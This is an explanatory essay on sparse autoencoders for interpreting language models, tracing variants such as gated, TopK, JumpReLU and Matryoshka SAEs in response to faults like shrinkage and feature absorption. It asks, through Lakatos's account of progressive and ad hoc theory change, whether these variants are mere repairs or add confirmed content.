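# Sparse autoencoder variants: ad hoc repairs or content-increasing changes?

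## What is a sparse autoencoder, and what went wrong with the first ones?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to reconstruct the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, using only a few active units from a very large set. Ideally, each unit stands for one thing a person can name, such as text in Arabic script or words that begin with S. SAEs are a tool of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what algorithms a trained network has learned by studying its internals. The technique took its present form in 2023, and *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu et al., 2025) listed thirteen variants. Many of the best-known variants responded to a fault that users had already noticed in earlier SAEs. The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos distinguished changes to a theory that only remove a known anomaly from changes that also yield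 new predictions, some of which then come true. To judge which kind the SAE variants are, we need to know what the original SAEs were, what their makers expected them to find, and in what order the faults and fixes appeared.

### Activations and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer of the network computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A layer of 512 neurons produces a vector of 512 activations per token. Trying to interpret this vector one neuron at a time mostly fails. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call neurons that respond to such unrelated inputs polysemantic.

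One explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which says that networks represent more features than they have dimensions. A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents. Under this hypothesis, each feature has its own direction in activation space, and the directions overlap. A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. An active feature also produces a weak signal along every direction that overlaps with its own, which is called interference. If features are rarely active, few of them interfere with each other on any one input, and a nonlinear function can filter out much of the interference.

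Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained a tiny network to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions, and varied how often the features were absent. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two opposed pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, as a pentagon. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an even smaller case, in which two features share a single dimension. As the features become rarer, a simple nonlinear decoder recovers both almost perfectly, while every linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. Elhage and colleagues cautioned that it was very unclear how much of their result would carry over to real networks.

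If it does carry over, the tool should look for more directions than there are dimensions (an *overcomplete* dictionary), with only a few active at a time. A vector of 512 numbers cannot by itself determine 4,096 unknowns, but it often can if nearly all of the unknowns are zero, a problem studied in compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics. Solving the problem exactly is computationally intractable. Bricken and colleagues instead used an autoencoder, an approximation that takes less computation, partly because it scales to billions of examples and partly because they worried that a stronger algorithm might recover features that the language model itself cannot access.

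### The baseline of 2023

Two groups published the design that later work treats as its starting point: Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, in September, and Bricken and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, in October. In the Anthropic version an activation vector x passes through an encoder and then a decoder:

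$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The vector f(x) holds one number for each unit, or *latent*. ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, so a latent is either off or positive. Each column of the decoder matrix is the direction that one latent writes back into the reconstruction x̂; together the columns make up the dictionary, and the number of latents is its width. Training minimises

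$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the latent activations times a constant λ. The designers wanted to keep the *number* of active latents small, but a count changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, so they used the sum as a trainable substitute.

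A simple example has two-dimensional activations and three latents. The decoder directions have length 1 and point 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−½, √3/2) and (−½, −√3/2). The encoder uses the same directions, all biases are zero, and λ is 0.1. If only the first feature is active, at strength 2, the activation is (2, 0). Its dot products with the three encoder directions are 2, −1 and −1. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so only the first latent fires, and the decoder reconstructs (2, 0) exactly. The loss is 0 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.2.

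Now let the first and second features both be active at strength 1. The activation is their sum, (½, √3/2), and the dot products are ½, ½ and −1. The right two latents fire, but at half the right strength, because the two features' directions point partly away from each other and each feature lowers the other's dot product. The reconstruction is half as long as it should be, with a squared error of ¼, a penalty of 0.1 and a loss of 0.35. This is interference, and inputs with few active features have less of it.

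The first input also shows why the decoder directions need a fixed length. If we halve every encoder output and double every decoder direction, the first latent falls from 2 to 1 and the penalty falls from 0.2 to 0.1, but the reconstruction stays the same. Training could repeat this indefinitely, pushing the penalty towards zero without switching off any latents. Both groups therefore kept the directions at length 1.

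Cunningham and colleagues tied the encoder to the decoder, as in the example, and studied the residual stream (the running vector that successive layers read from and add to) of two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. Bricken and colleagues let the encoder differ from the decoder. They found that latents with similar dictionary directions had encoder directions further apart, which reduces crosstalk. They trained autoencoders with widths from 512 to 131,072 on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer model with 512 neurons, and did most of their analysis at a width of 4,096.

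### How to score one

*L0* is the average number of latents active on an input. In the example, one latent is active on the first input and two on the second, so L0 is 1.5.

*Variance explained* measures fidelity. It is 1 minus the ratio of the SAE's squared error to the squared error of always guessing the average activation. For the two inputs above, the SAE's total squared error is 0.25 and guessing the average gives 1.5, so the SAE explains about 83% of the variance.

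*Loss recovered* measures fidelity by its consequences for the language model. One replaces the activations with the SAE's reconstruction, lets the model carry on, and sees how much worse it predicts the next token. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, write it as

$$1 - \frac{CE(\text{SAE}) - CE(\text{original})}{CE(\text{zero}) - CE(\text{original})}$$

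where CE is the model's average prediction loss and "zero" means replacing the activations with zeros. Bricken and colleagues recovered 79% with 4,096 latents and 94.5% with 131,072. The measure flatters, since wiping out a layer can do enormous damage and almost anything looks good beside it. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, scored 98.2% with a 16-million-latent SAE on OpenAI's GPT-4. Yet the model with that SAE spliced in predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing budget.

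Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) note in *Jumping Ahead* that, for a given training method and width, more sparsity typically means less fidelity. So researchers train a series of SAEs at different sparsity settings, plot fidelity against L0, and prefer the method whose curve is higher. They first argued for most of the variants with a plot of this sort, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per input could reconstruct everything perfectly by having a latent for every possible activation, yet nobody would learn anything about the model from it.

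### What the baseline was supposed to find

A better curve doesn't show whether the latents correspond to anything in the model. Cunningham and colleagues explicitly said that the latents should. They assumed that each activation is a sparse combination of the network's unknown "ground truth" features, and they wanted a dictionary with a latent pointing in approximately the direction of each feature. They concluded that a scalable method can resolve superposition.

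Bricken and colleagues were more guarded, and took no position on whether models really consist of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. But they conjectured that there is an idealised set of features that an unlimited dictionary would return, and that a narrower dictionary represents the same features more coarsely. If so, the exact width matters little, because a dictionary with too few latents still gives a usable summary.

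Their evidence is valuable because much of it concerns things the training never optimised. One latent fired mostly on Arabic script, which made up 81% of the tokens that activated it but only 0.13% of the training tokens. Removing that latent's contribution made the model worse at predicting Arabic-script text, although the SAE was trained only on activations, not on their effect on the output. When the group trained a second language model from a different random start, the typical latent had a counterpart in it with a correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. When they shuffled the language model's weights, the SAE mostly learned latents for single tokens, plus others that nobody could interpret. Cunningham and colleagues showed that automatically written descriptions predicted the behaviour of latents better than that of neurons or of directions from older statistical methods,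 though this advantage nearly disappeared in the final layer.

This supports the claim that latents often track something the model uses. It is far from showing that there is one latent per feature, and some of the evidence is now weaker. Shi and colleagues report a 2026 experiment in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. The paper on gated SAEs remarks in a footnote that a sparse and interpretable decomposition would be useful even if the superposition hypothesis were false. Someone who holds only this more modest view can treat a new variant as simply a more useful tool. A variant can be wrong only under the stronger claim that its dictionary approaches the model's own features, and that claim is the standard that matters for Lakatos's question.

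### Four faults

The L1 penalty makes the autoencoder systematically underestimate latent activations, a problem called *shrinkage*. For example, if a single latent has a true value of 1 and λ is 1, the loss is lowest when the latent's activation is ½. Benjamin Wright and Lee Sharkey described the problem before the first of the 2024 variants appeared.

*Dead latents* never or almost never fire. A latent is commonly counted as dead if it doesn't fire over 10 million tokens. Gao and colleagues cite an Anthropic SAE in which only 12 million of 34 million latents were alive, and found up to 90% dead in their own runs when they took no countermeasures. Bricken and colleagues had already found dead latents in 2023, along with a cluster of latents that fired about once in 10 million tokens and almost never had a recognisable meaning.

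*Feature splitting* is the replacement of one general latent by several specific ones as the dictionary widens. Bricken and colleagues found one latent for base64 (a way of writing binary data as text) at a width of 512, three at 4,096, and many more at 16,384. Whether this is a fault is disputed. Bricken and colleagues see it as refinement, but Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues object in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) that a dictionary with separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks may have lost the general feature "punctuation mark", which the model might well use.

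*Feature absorption* is harder to defend. A general latent fails to fire on cases that a more specific latent has taken over. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a latent that fired on most tokens starting with S but not on "short", where a latent for that word fired instead and carried the information about the first letter. Someone using the first latent to detect tokens starting with S would have had no warning that it missed some. They found absorption in all of the hundreds of language-model SAEs they tested.

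### The order of events

Three SAE variants from 2024 use an explicit gate or threshold to decide which latents count as active. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) then loosened one of them, the TopK SAE, which allows every input exactly k active latents. A BatchTopK SAE instead keeps the Bk largest activations in a batch of B inputs, so one input can use more than k latents and another fewer (described in the review *Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026).

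| Date | Work | What it introduced | Fault or limit it addressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| September and October 2023 | Cunningham and colleagues; Bricken and colleagues | ReLU encoder with L1 penalty | Polysemantic neurons |
| April 2024 | Rajamanoharan and colleagues | Gated SAE: separate steps for whether a latent fires and how strongly | Shrinkage |
| June 2024 | Gao and colleagues | TopK SAE: only the k largest latents stay on | Shrinkage, dead latents, awkward tuning of sparsity |
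| July 2024 | Rajamanoharan and colleagues | JumpReLU SAE: a learned threshold for each latent and a penalty on L0 itself | Shrinkage, weak false activations |
| September 2024 | Chanin and colleagues | The name "feature absorption" and a way to measure it | None (a diagnosis) |
| December 2024, after a post in July | Bussmann and colleagues | BatchTopK SAE: a sparsity budget for a whole batch | TopK's fixed number of latents per input |
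| March 2025, after earlier posts | Bussmann and colleagues | Matryoshka SAE: nested dictionaries, each of which must rebuild the input alone | Splitting and absorption |

The Gated, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs were all public before absorption had been named or measured. Their designers were working on shrinkage, dead latents and the sparsity–fidelity curve, and could not have tuned their methods to score well on absorption. Measuring absorption in these three SAEs is therefore an independent test of whether they bring latents closer to the model's features. The same measurement is much weaker evidence for the Matryoshka SAE, which was designed to reduce absorption, so the case for it has to rest on other results.

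The BatchTopK paper came out three months after the diagnosis of absorption, but its authors had already described the method in an online post in July 2024, so absorption is as independent a test of BatchTopK as of the other three. Researchers had seen signs of absorption before September 2024. Bricken and colleagues noticed that their Arabic-script latent missed five instances of the prefix "al-", and that another Arabic latent fired in exactly those places. Cunningham and colleagues had a latent that fired only on apostrophes, but not on all of them. Anyone designing a variant in the spring of 2024 could have read about these gaps, but had no explanation of why they arise and no metric to reduce.

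## When is a repair ad hoc, and can the test apply to a training method?

Every SAE variant in that table was a response to a known fault or limit. This alone doesn't count against them, because scientists often change theories to deal with awkward results, and some famous successes in physics began that way. Lakatos judged such changes by what they added beyond the fix.

### Progressive and degenerating series

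The philosopher Imre Lakatos set out his test in a 1970 essay in Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*. He was revising Karl Popper's view that a theory is scientific only if observations could refute it, and that scientists should take refutations seriously when they come. Lakatos thought that following this rule would mean rejecting a good deal of excellent science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) gives one of his main examples. Astronomers knew for decades that Newton's mechanics could not account for a shift in Mercury's orbit, but they kept Newton's theory until Einstein offered a better one. They could do so because Newton's laws predict nothing about the night sky on their own. Astronomers must also make assumptions about the number, masses and positions of the planets, and when a prediction fails, one of those assumptions may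 be wrong.

If a change of assumptions can save any theory from any result, we need standards for judging such changes. Lakatos therefore appraised series of theories. Each theory in a series changes its predecessor's assumptions to deal with an anomaly and keeps what its predecessor got right. The series is *theoretically progressive* if each new theory has *excess content*, meaning it predicts some fact that its predecessor gave no reason to expect. It is *empirically progressive* if tests then confirm some of this content. Lakatos called a series progressive if it is both, and degenerating otherwise.

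He also required a new fact to be improbable, or even impossible, given what people knew before. Someone who already knows that swan A is white makes no progress by announcing that all swans are white, because this leads only to more facts of the same sort, such as that swan B is white. The usual argument for an SAE variant is a higher sparsity–fidelity curve, which its designers then reproduce in other layers and other language models. The extra curves make the first result more reliable, but they don't count as new facts because they are the same sort of result.

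In Lakatos's terms, the *hard core* of a research programme is the set of claims its adherents have decided not to give up, and the *protective belt* is the set of auxiliary assumptions they change instead when a prediction fails. For SAEs, a plausible hard core is that a model's activations are sparse combinations of its own feature directions, and that a trained dictionary can find those directions. The belt would then include the assumptions that an L1 penalty is a harmless substitute for L0, that one linear layer followed by a ReLU can detect a feature, and that the dictionary is wide enough. SAE researchers have not adopted this division. It is a reconstruction, as Lakatos's own case histories were, and it helps show where each variant made its change.

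Lakatos's test requires every change to add content, but it requires confirmation only now and then, because a good programme may go through a long run of failed predictions. Its verdicts are also provisional, and later evidence undermined one of them. In 1974 Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's encouragement, argued that environmental explanations of IQ differences between groups formed a degenerating programme compared with hereditary ones. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, thirteen years later James Flynn reported large differences in scores between generations of the same populations. Heredity could not explain these differences, and the environmental programme became the stronger of the two.

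### Three senses of "ad hoc"

Lakatos distinguished three senses in which a change can be ad hoc. In the first, the change predicts nothing new. In the second, it predicts something new, but tests confirm none of it. From here on, *ad hoc repair* covers the first two senses and means a change that removes a known anomaly but yields no confirmed new predictions.

A change is ad hoc in the third sense if it does not follow from a programme's *positive heuristic*, even if it makes new predictions and some of them come true. A positive heuristic is a partly worked-out plan for developing the programme's theories, and Lakatos thought that a mature programme has one. Newton, for example, began with a single point-like planet going round a fixed point-like sun. His third law of motion ruled out a fixed sun, so he let both bodies move round their common centre of gravity. He then added more planets,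 replaced the points with balls, set the balls spinning, and let the planets pull on each other. No awkward observation prompted the early steps, and Newton could foresee most of them. Lakatos's example of a change that was ad hoc in this sense was Max Planck's radiation formula of 1900. Lakatos had a low opinion of fields that advance only by patches of this kind, and named social psychology as one.

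SAE research had a plan of sorts from the beginning, although the alternation of faults and fixes makes it look rather like a series of patches. Rajamanoharan and colleagues' paper on gated SAEs describes the intuition behind SAE training as getting the best reconstruction at a given L0, and treats the L1 penalty as something researchers settle for in practice. A variant that brings training closer to that aim therefore follows from the plan, while a coefficient that someone found by trying fifty values does not, however well it works.

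### Epicycles and Neptune

The textbook example of an ad hoc repair is the epicycle in ancient astronomy. Mars usually drifts eastward against the stars, but it occasionally stops and moves backwards before resuming its course. A planet on a simple circle around a stationary earth would never do this. Ptolemaic astronomers therefore put Mars on a small circle, the epicycle, whose centre moves along the large one, and chose the epicycle's size and speed to reproduce the backward motion. According to the textbooks, the epicycle accounted for nothing else.

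The usual contrast is with the discovery of Neptune. In the 1840s, Uranus was straying from its predicted path. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier independently kept Newton's laws, dropped the assumption that Uranus was the outermost planet, and calculated the mass and orbit a further planet would need to cause the discrepancy. Astronomers found it in 1846. Like the Ptolemaists, Adams and Le Verrier were responding to a known anomaly and used its details to set the values in their hypothesis. But their hypothesis also predicted the position of an unseen planet, which astronomers could check with a telescope.

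Worrall (2003), in *Adhocness and Content-Increase*, shows that textbooks are unfair to dismiss the epicycle as ad hoc. If planets look brighter when they are nearer, a planet on an epicycle should be brightest in the middle of its backward loop, and it is. The epicycle therefore had excess content, which observation confirmed. Copernicus's theory still has more support. If the earth moves round the sun, it will periodically overtake Mars, which will then seem to go backwards and will also be at its nearest and brightest. The backward motion and the brightness both follow without setting any value to fit them. The Ptolemaists had to use the backward motion to set the size and speed of the epicycle, so only the brightness counts in their favour. On this view, whether one change is ad hoc matters less than how much support each rival theory has overall.

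Worrall takes a purer case from pseudoscience. Immanuel Velikovsky claimed that a comet had passed close to the earth in biblical times and parted the Red Sea. Other literate cultures should have recorded such catastrophes, but several with good records did not. Velikovsky proposed that these cultures had suffered collective amnesia. The only way to tell which cultures had it was to see whose records contradicted him, so the proposal made no new prediction and was ad hoc in Lakatos's first sense. The planet Vulcan illustrates the second sense. Le Verrier proposed it, closer to the sun than Mercury, to explain Mercury's orbit, using the same reasoning that had worked for Neptune. Astronomers searched for it during eclipses and found nothing. Nobody could have told in advance from the quality of the reasoning which of the two planets existed, and a persuasive derivation of a new SAE cannot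 settle its merits either.

There is a technical difficulty with the phrase "excess content", which Worrall takes from the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum. Write T for Newton's laws, A for the old assumption that there are seven planets, and A′ for the new assumption that there are eight. It is natural to say that T together with A′ has more content than T together with A, in the sense that it implies everything the old system implied and more besides. But the old system implied that there is no eighth planet, and the new one denies it. Neither set of consequences contains the other:

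$$C(T \wedge A) \not\subset C(T \wedge A')$$

Worrall's remedy is to compare only *correct* testable consequences and to exclude the data used to build the change. SAEs require the same remedy, because two SAEs trained by different methods break the same activation into different parts. A newer SAE therefore rarely contains everything in the older one plus something more, but we can compare how many independent, correct consequences each supports.

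### What makes a fact new

Much now depends on what "new" means. Carrier, in *On Novel Facts* (1988), reviews the main answers that Lakatos's followers and critics gave.

Lakatos at first defined new facts as "hitherto unexpected", which in practice meant facts that nobody knew yet. This is too strict. When Einstein explained the shift in Mercury's orbit, astronomers had known about it for most of a century, yet it seems absurd to give him no credit. In 1973 Elie Zahar proposed that a fact is new for a hypothesis if it was not part of the problem that the hypothesis was built to solve. John Worrall put it this way: "one can't use the same fact twice", once to construct a theory and again to support it. A fact that passes this test is *use-novel*, even if it is old. Zahar counted the shift in Mercury's orbit as use-novel for Einstein's theory. Votsis (2016), in *Ad Hoc Hypotheses and the Monsters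 Within*, sides with the historians John Earman and Clark Glymour, who argue that Einstein was trying to explain the shift all along.

Alan Musgrave proposed in 1974 that a fact is novel, and so supports a theory, if the theory's best available rival rules it out or makes it improbable. On his view, it doesn't matter when people learned of the fact or whether the theory's author was trying to explain it.

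These readings disagree about the first SAE repairs. The gated SAE was designed to remove shrinkage. If it succeeded, that success adds no support on the first reading, because the fault was already known. It adds none on Zahar's reading either, because the fault was used in the design. On Musgrave's reading the success does count, because the older SAE with its L1 penalty leads us to expect shrinkage and the gated SAE does not.

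Worrall objected, and Carrier agrees, that Musgrave's rule can reward a theory's supporters merely for being quick. If two rival theories both fail to explain some fact, and the supporters of one hastily add it to their theory as an extra assumption, the rule gives them credit for the fact and denies the same credit to the other side. Applied to SAEs, the rule would reward whoever first published any cure for a known fault, however arbitrary the cure.

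Zahar's reading also has problems. Musgrave objected that it makes a theory's merit depend on its author's biography. Votsis adds that if two scientists arrive at the same hypothesis, but only one was trying to explain a certain fact, the hypothesis is ad hoc for that scientist and not for the other. Biographies are also hard to establish. Carrier lists at least six accounts of what led Antoine Lavoisier to his oxygen theory, including diamonds that vanish and metals that gain weight when heated, and each account would give the theory a different set of supporting evidence. Michael Gardner suggested asking only whether the author knew the fact. Carrier replies that the same theory would then deserve more praise the less its author knew.

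Worrall and others later judged whether a fact had been used by what the construction of the theory required, rather than by what the scientist had in mind. If a fact fixed the value of an adjustable quantity, it was used. Carrier objects that this criterion is clear only in a limited range of cases, such as the fitting of parameters. But fitting parameters is most of the work in machine learning. Designers choose penalty coefficients, thresholds and widths by looking at scores, and a score that guided those choices cannot serve as independent support. A paper need not list every score its designers looked at, but dates can help show which ones they could not have used. Absorption was not entirely unknown before September 2024, as the strictest standard would require, but no metric for it existed, so it was use-novel for the variants of that spring and summer.

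Carrier proposes that a hypothesis explains a fact in a way that is not ad hoc if it also explains at least one other, independent fact, which the rival theory either gets wrong or does not cover. To decide which facts are independent, he counts each regular relation between two measurable quantities as a single fact. Evangelista Torricelli proposed that we live at the bottom of a sea of air, whose weight holds up the liquid in a pump. This explained why suction pumps could not raise water more than about ten metres. It also implied that a denser liquid would rise less far, and that any liquid would rise less far on a mountain. Experiments confirmed both, which makes three facts. Testing more liquids or climbing more mountains would only have established the same three more firmly. Similarly, a better sparsity–fidelity curve in a tenth language model would only add support for the same fact.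 A link between the variant and something else measurable, such as how reliably its latents detect a property that we can check independently, would be a second fact.

For SAEs, it seems best to combine Zahar's condition with Musgrave's. A result is confirmed excess content if it follows from the claim behind the variant but not from the claim behind its predecessor, and the designers did not use it in building the variant. This test is demanding, but a result can pass it even if the designers already knew about it.

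### Rival accounts of ad hocness

Schindler, in *A coherentist conception of ad hoc hypotheses*, reports that the most popular view among philosophers is that a hypothesis is ad hoc when it has no *independent support*, meaning no evidence except the evidence that prompted it. This is close to Lakatos's second sense, but the two can differ before independent evidence is found. On the popular view, the Neptune hypothesis was ad hoc until someone saw the planet in 1846, whereas for Lakatos it was theoretically progressive once Adams and Le Verrier could predict where to look.

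Schindler rejects the independent-support view, and at least one historical case supports him. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley failed to detect the earth's motion through the ether, the medium in which light waves supposedly travelled. Hendrik Lorentz and George FitzGerald reconciled this result with the ether by proposing that bodies shrink slightly in the direction of their motion. Popper used this as his example of a hypothesis that nobody could test independently. Grünbaum pointed out that it could be tested, and the Kennedy–Thorndike experiment counted against it. But the physicists who disliked the hypothesis did not base their objections on such a test. Lorentz himself admitted that he was relying on an assumption about the forces between molecules that there was no reason to make.

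Schindler builds his own account on that complaint. A hypothesis introduced to save a theory is ad hoc if neither the theory nor accepted background knowledge gives good reason to believe it. By this standard, the hypothesis that Neptune existed was never ad hoc, because Newton's theory and the wobbles of Uranus gave good reason to expect another planet. The Higgs mechanism, which physicists use to explain why particles have mass, is still ad hoc. It requires many values that physicists have to put in by hand, and the discovery of the Higgs boson did not explain them. For Lakatos, a confirmed new particle is an outstanding example of excess content, so the mechanism could be ad hoc only in his third sense.

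The same disagreement could arise over an SAE. Suppose that a group carefully derives a new penalty from the superposition hypothesis, and that the penalty fixes a known fault but yields no other predictions. The change is ad hoc for Lakatos but not for Schindler. Now suppose that another group finds a strange training schedule by trial and error and claims, without being able to say why, that it brings latents closer to the model's features. If the resulting SAE then does well on several tests that the group never used, the change has confirmed excess content for Lakatos but remains ad hoc for Schindler. Lakatos's priorities are better for finding out whether the variants have taught us anything about language models, because superposition is flexible enough to motivate many different designs, which makes a good derivation easy to produce. But the tests must be independent, because a group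 that tries enough schedules will eventually find one that does well on a few tests by chance.

A more radical response is that the label means nothing. Hunt, in *On Ad Hoc Hypotheses* (2012), concludes that scientists who call a hypothesis ad hoc are expressing an aesthetic judgement, and that the term is unhelpful because later data can reverse it. On this view, someone who calls an SAE variant ad hoc is only saying that they find it ugly. Schindler replies that scientists who disagree about a hypothesis may simply be mistaken, and that if ad hoc hypotheses were as good as any others, people could go on patching a failing theory forever. Hunt's point about later data is less damaging to Lakatos, who expected verdicts to change as evidence came in. Even without the term, we can still ask whether a change led to anything correct beyond removing a fault.

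Votsis also avoids the word, but his reason is that excess content is too easy to obtain. For example, we can add to the hypothesis that Zeus lights up the sky with thunderbolts when he is angry the claim that objects near the earth's surface fall with an acceleration of 9.81 metres per second squared. The combination has testable content well beyond lightning, and tests confirm it, but the part about Zeus is no better than before. Lakatos knew of this problem and answered that the added claim must be connected to the rest by more than the word "and". Votsis tries to define that connection. Roughly, two parts of a hypothesis are *disjointed* if they share no consequence that is even partly true, if neither makes the other more or less probable, and if everything they imply together already follows from one of them alone. He calls a hypothesis built from such parts monstrous, after Frankenstein's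 creature, and concedes that his measure of monstrousness cannot yet be used in practice.

The warning applies to SAEs because designers often change several things at once. If a group publishes a new activation function together with an unrelated trick for reviving dead latents, a surprising success of the activation function is no evidence for the idea behind the trick. The whole package would not be ad hoc in Lakatos's first two senses, but Votsis would want to judge each change separately.

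### What a training method claims

All these accounts are about hypotheses, but an SAE variant is a method. A loss function is neither true nor false, and an instruction such as "Penalise the number of active latents" predicts nothing. We can still appraise the claim about activations that is supposed to make the method a good one. Some researchers go further and argue that every encoder presupposes a particular geometry of concepts, but the appraisal doesn't depend on that argument, because designers usually give a reason for their change that could be wrong.

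A designer can make a weak or a strong claim about the same change. Suppose the designer removes the L1 penalty from the strengths of active latents. The weak claim is only that this will fix shrinkage, meaning that the strengths will no longer be too low. This follows almost by arithmetic from the loss function, and would hold for any activations, even random numbers. The strong claim is that the penalty also pulled latents away from the model's real features, so latents trained without it will match those features better. This claim can be tested in ways unrelated to shrinkage, and it could fail those tests.

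Lakatos had already used his ideas on work that made no empirical predictions. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he accused Rudolf Carnap's programme in inductive logic of degenerating. Carnap had set out to show how evidence can partly confirm scientific theories. He ran into technical problems, his solutions to some of them raised further problems, and he ended up writing about drawing coloured balls from urns. Lakatos accepted a change of problem if the new one was more interesting, but he objected to a programme that solves only the problems it has itself created. The comparison is uncomfortable for SAE research because shrinkage comes from the L1 penalty that researchers added, not from language models. We would learn nothing new about language models from a series of papers that only removed shrinkage.

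An engineer may answer that this is the wrong standard, since a new tyre has to grip the road but doesn't have to predict a novel fact. The paper on gated SAEs gives this view some support. In the footnote on superposition mentioned in the previous section, Rajamanoharan and colleagues accept that a model may represent part of its computation non-linearly, where an SAE can't capture it, but hold that the SAE could still be useful. They also use the word "feature" only for the directions that an SAE has learned, which need not be interpretable, to avoid having to define what a feature of the model is. If a designer claims no more than this, a better curve for a reasonable amount of compute is a good result.

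The engineer is right that a verdict of "ad hoc" would be no reason to go back to the L1 penalty. Lakatos made a similar concession when Paul Feyerabend pressed him on whether scientists should abandon degenerating programmes. He said his criterion was for appraising research, not advice about what to work on.

But few people want an SAE only to compress activations. The same researchers introduce SAEs as a technique for discovering interpretable features in language models, and say their field aims to explain how networks produce their outputs in terms of the algorithms they have learned. Such an explanation can be false. Even in the footnote, usefulness depends on finding "a faithful, sparse and interpretable decomposition", and the uses mentioned are understanding a model's representations and intervening on them. An SAE serves these uses only if the claim behind it is at least roughly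 true. A first-letter detector that misses words through absorption fails because its latent does not correspond to what the model represents. The engineering objection therefore applies to a variant whose designers promise only better reconstruction, but not to one that researchers use as evidence about a model.

### Five questions for each variant

To apply the test, we can ask the same five questions of each variant. The 2023 baseline shows how they work.

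1. **What claim about activations does the variant embody?** For the baseline, it is that activations are sparse combinations of feature directions which a dictionary can recover. If the only claim on offer is that a new objective scores better, there is nothing further to test.

2. **Which fault did the designers know about?** Removing that fault shows that the method does its job, but gives the underlying claim no independent support. The designers of the baseline knew that single neurons respond to unrelated inputs, so finding units that are easier to interpret was the purpose of the exercise.

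3. **What else does the claim imply, which its predecessor did not?** If the baseline's latents track something that the model uses, then removing one should damage the matching part of the model's behaviour, although training never took that behaviour into account.

4. **Did anyone state this implication before running the test?** A prediction on record makes it harder to report only the tests that went well. Bricken and colleagues published their conjectures and their results together, so a reader cannot tell which came first. Where there was no advance statement, dates may still show that the designers could not have used the result.

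5. **What did the test find, new faults included?** Removing the baseline's Arabic-script latent did make the model worse at predicting Arabic script. The same SAEs also had shrunken activations and many dead latents, which were not problems for people who studied neurons. Lakatos would not have treated new faults as fatal, since Newton's followers kept producing fresh counterexamples and resolving them. But a fault that contradicts the claim in the first question counts against it, even if the variant has the best curve on the plot.

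## Did gated autoencoders do more than undo shrinkage?

The case for the gated SAE as more than a repair for shrinkage is that the L1 penalty also distorts the directions an autoencoder learns.

### Where shrinkage comes from

Suppose that one latent has to represent a feature of strength 1, and that its decoder direction is already correct. If the latent's activation is f, the squared error is (1 − f)² and the penalty is λf, so training minimises

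$$(1 - f)^2 + \lambda f$$

The slope of this expression is −2(1 − f) + λ, which is zero when

$$f = 1 - \frac{\lambda}{2}$$

With λ = 1, this gives the ½ from the earlier example. A smaller λ reduces the shrinkage, but no positive λ removes it. The squared error is flat at its minimum, so lowering f slightly below 1 adds almost no error, while the penalty falls in proportion to f.

For a feature of strength g, the same calculation gives an activation of g − λ/2. Every active latent loses the same absolute amount, so weak features lose the largest share of their strength. With λ = 1, a feature of strength 10 loses 5%, and one weaker than ½ disappears. How often the feature occurs makes no difference, because both loss terms are zero when it is absent.

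Shrinkage in SAEs trained with an L1 penalty was predictable from a statistics textbook in 2023, because statisticians already knew the effect from the Lasso ("least absolute shrinkage and selection operator"), a form of regression with the same penalty. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) traces the first description of the effect to Robert Tibshirani's 1996 paper on L1 penalties. By 2009, statisticians could also correct it by selecting variables with the Lasso and then refitting the regression on those variables without the penalty.

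### The rescaling patch

In February 2024 Wright and Sharkey, in *Fixing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, applied much the same fix to SAEs. They trained an SAE with 2,048 latents on each layer of Pythia-70M. In every layer but the last, the reconstructions were on average less than 90% as long as the original activations. They then froze the encoder, gave each latent a multiplier, and trained the multipliers without an L1 penalty. The encoder had to stay frozen because when they trained parts of it too, many more latents fired, since nothing was left to keep the code sparse.

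The multipliers alone reduced the squared error by 6% and removed 16% of the extra perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) that the SAEs had caused. Retraining the decoder too raised these figures to 9% and 24%. The same latents fired on the same inputs as before, and the decoder directions barely changed, with an average cosine similarity of 0.983 between old and new (1 means no change). *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) used almost the same fine-tuning a few months later.

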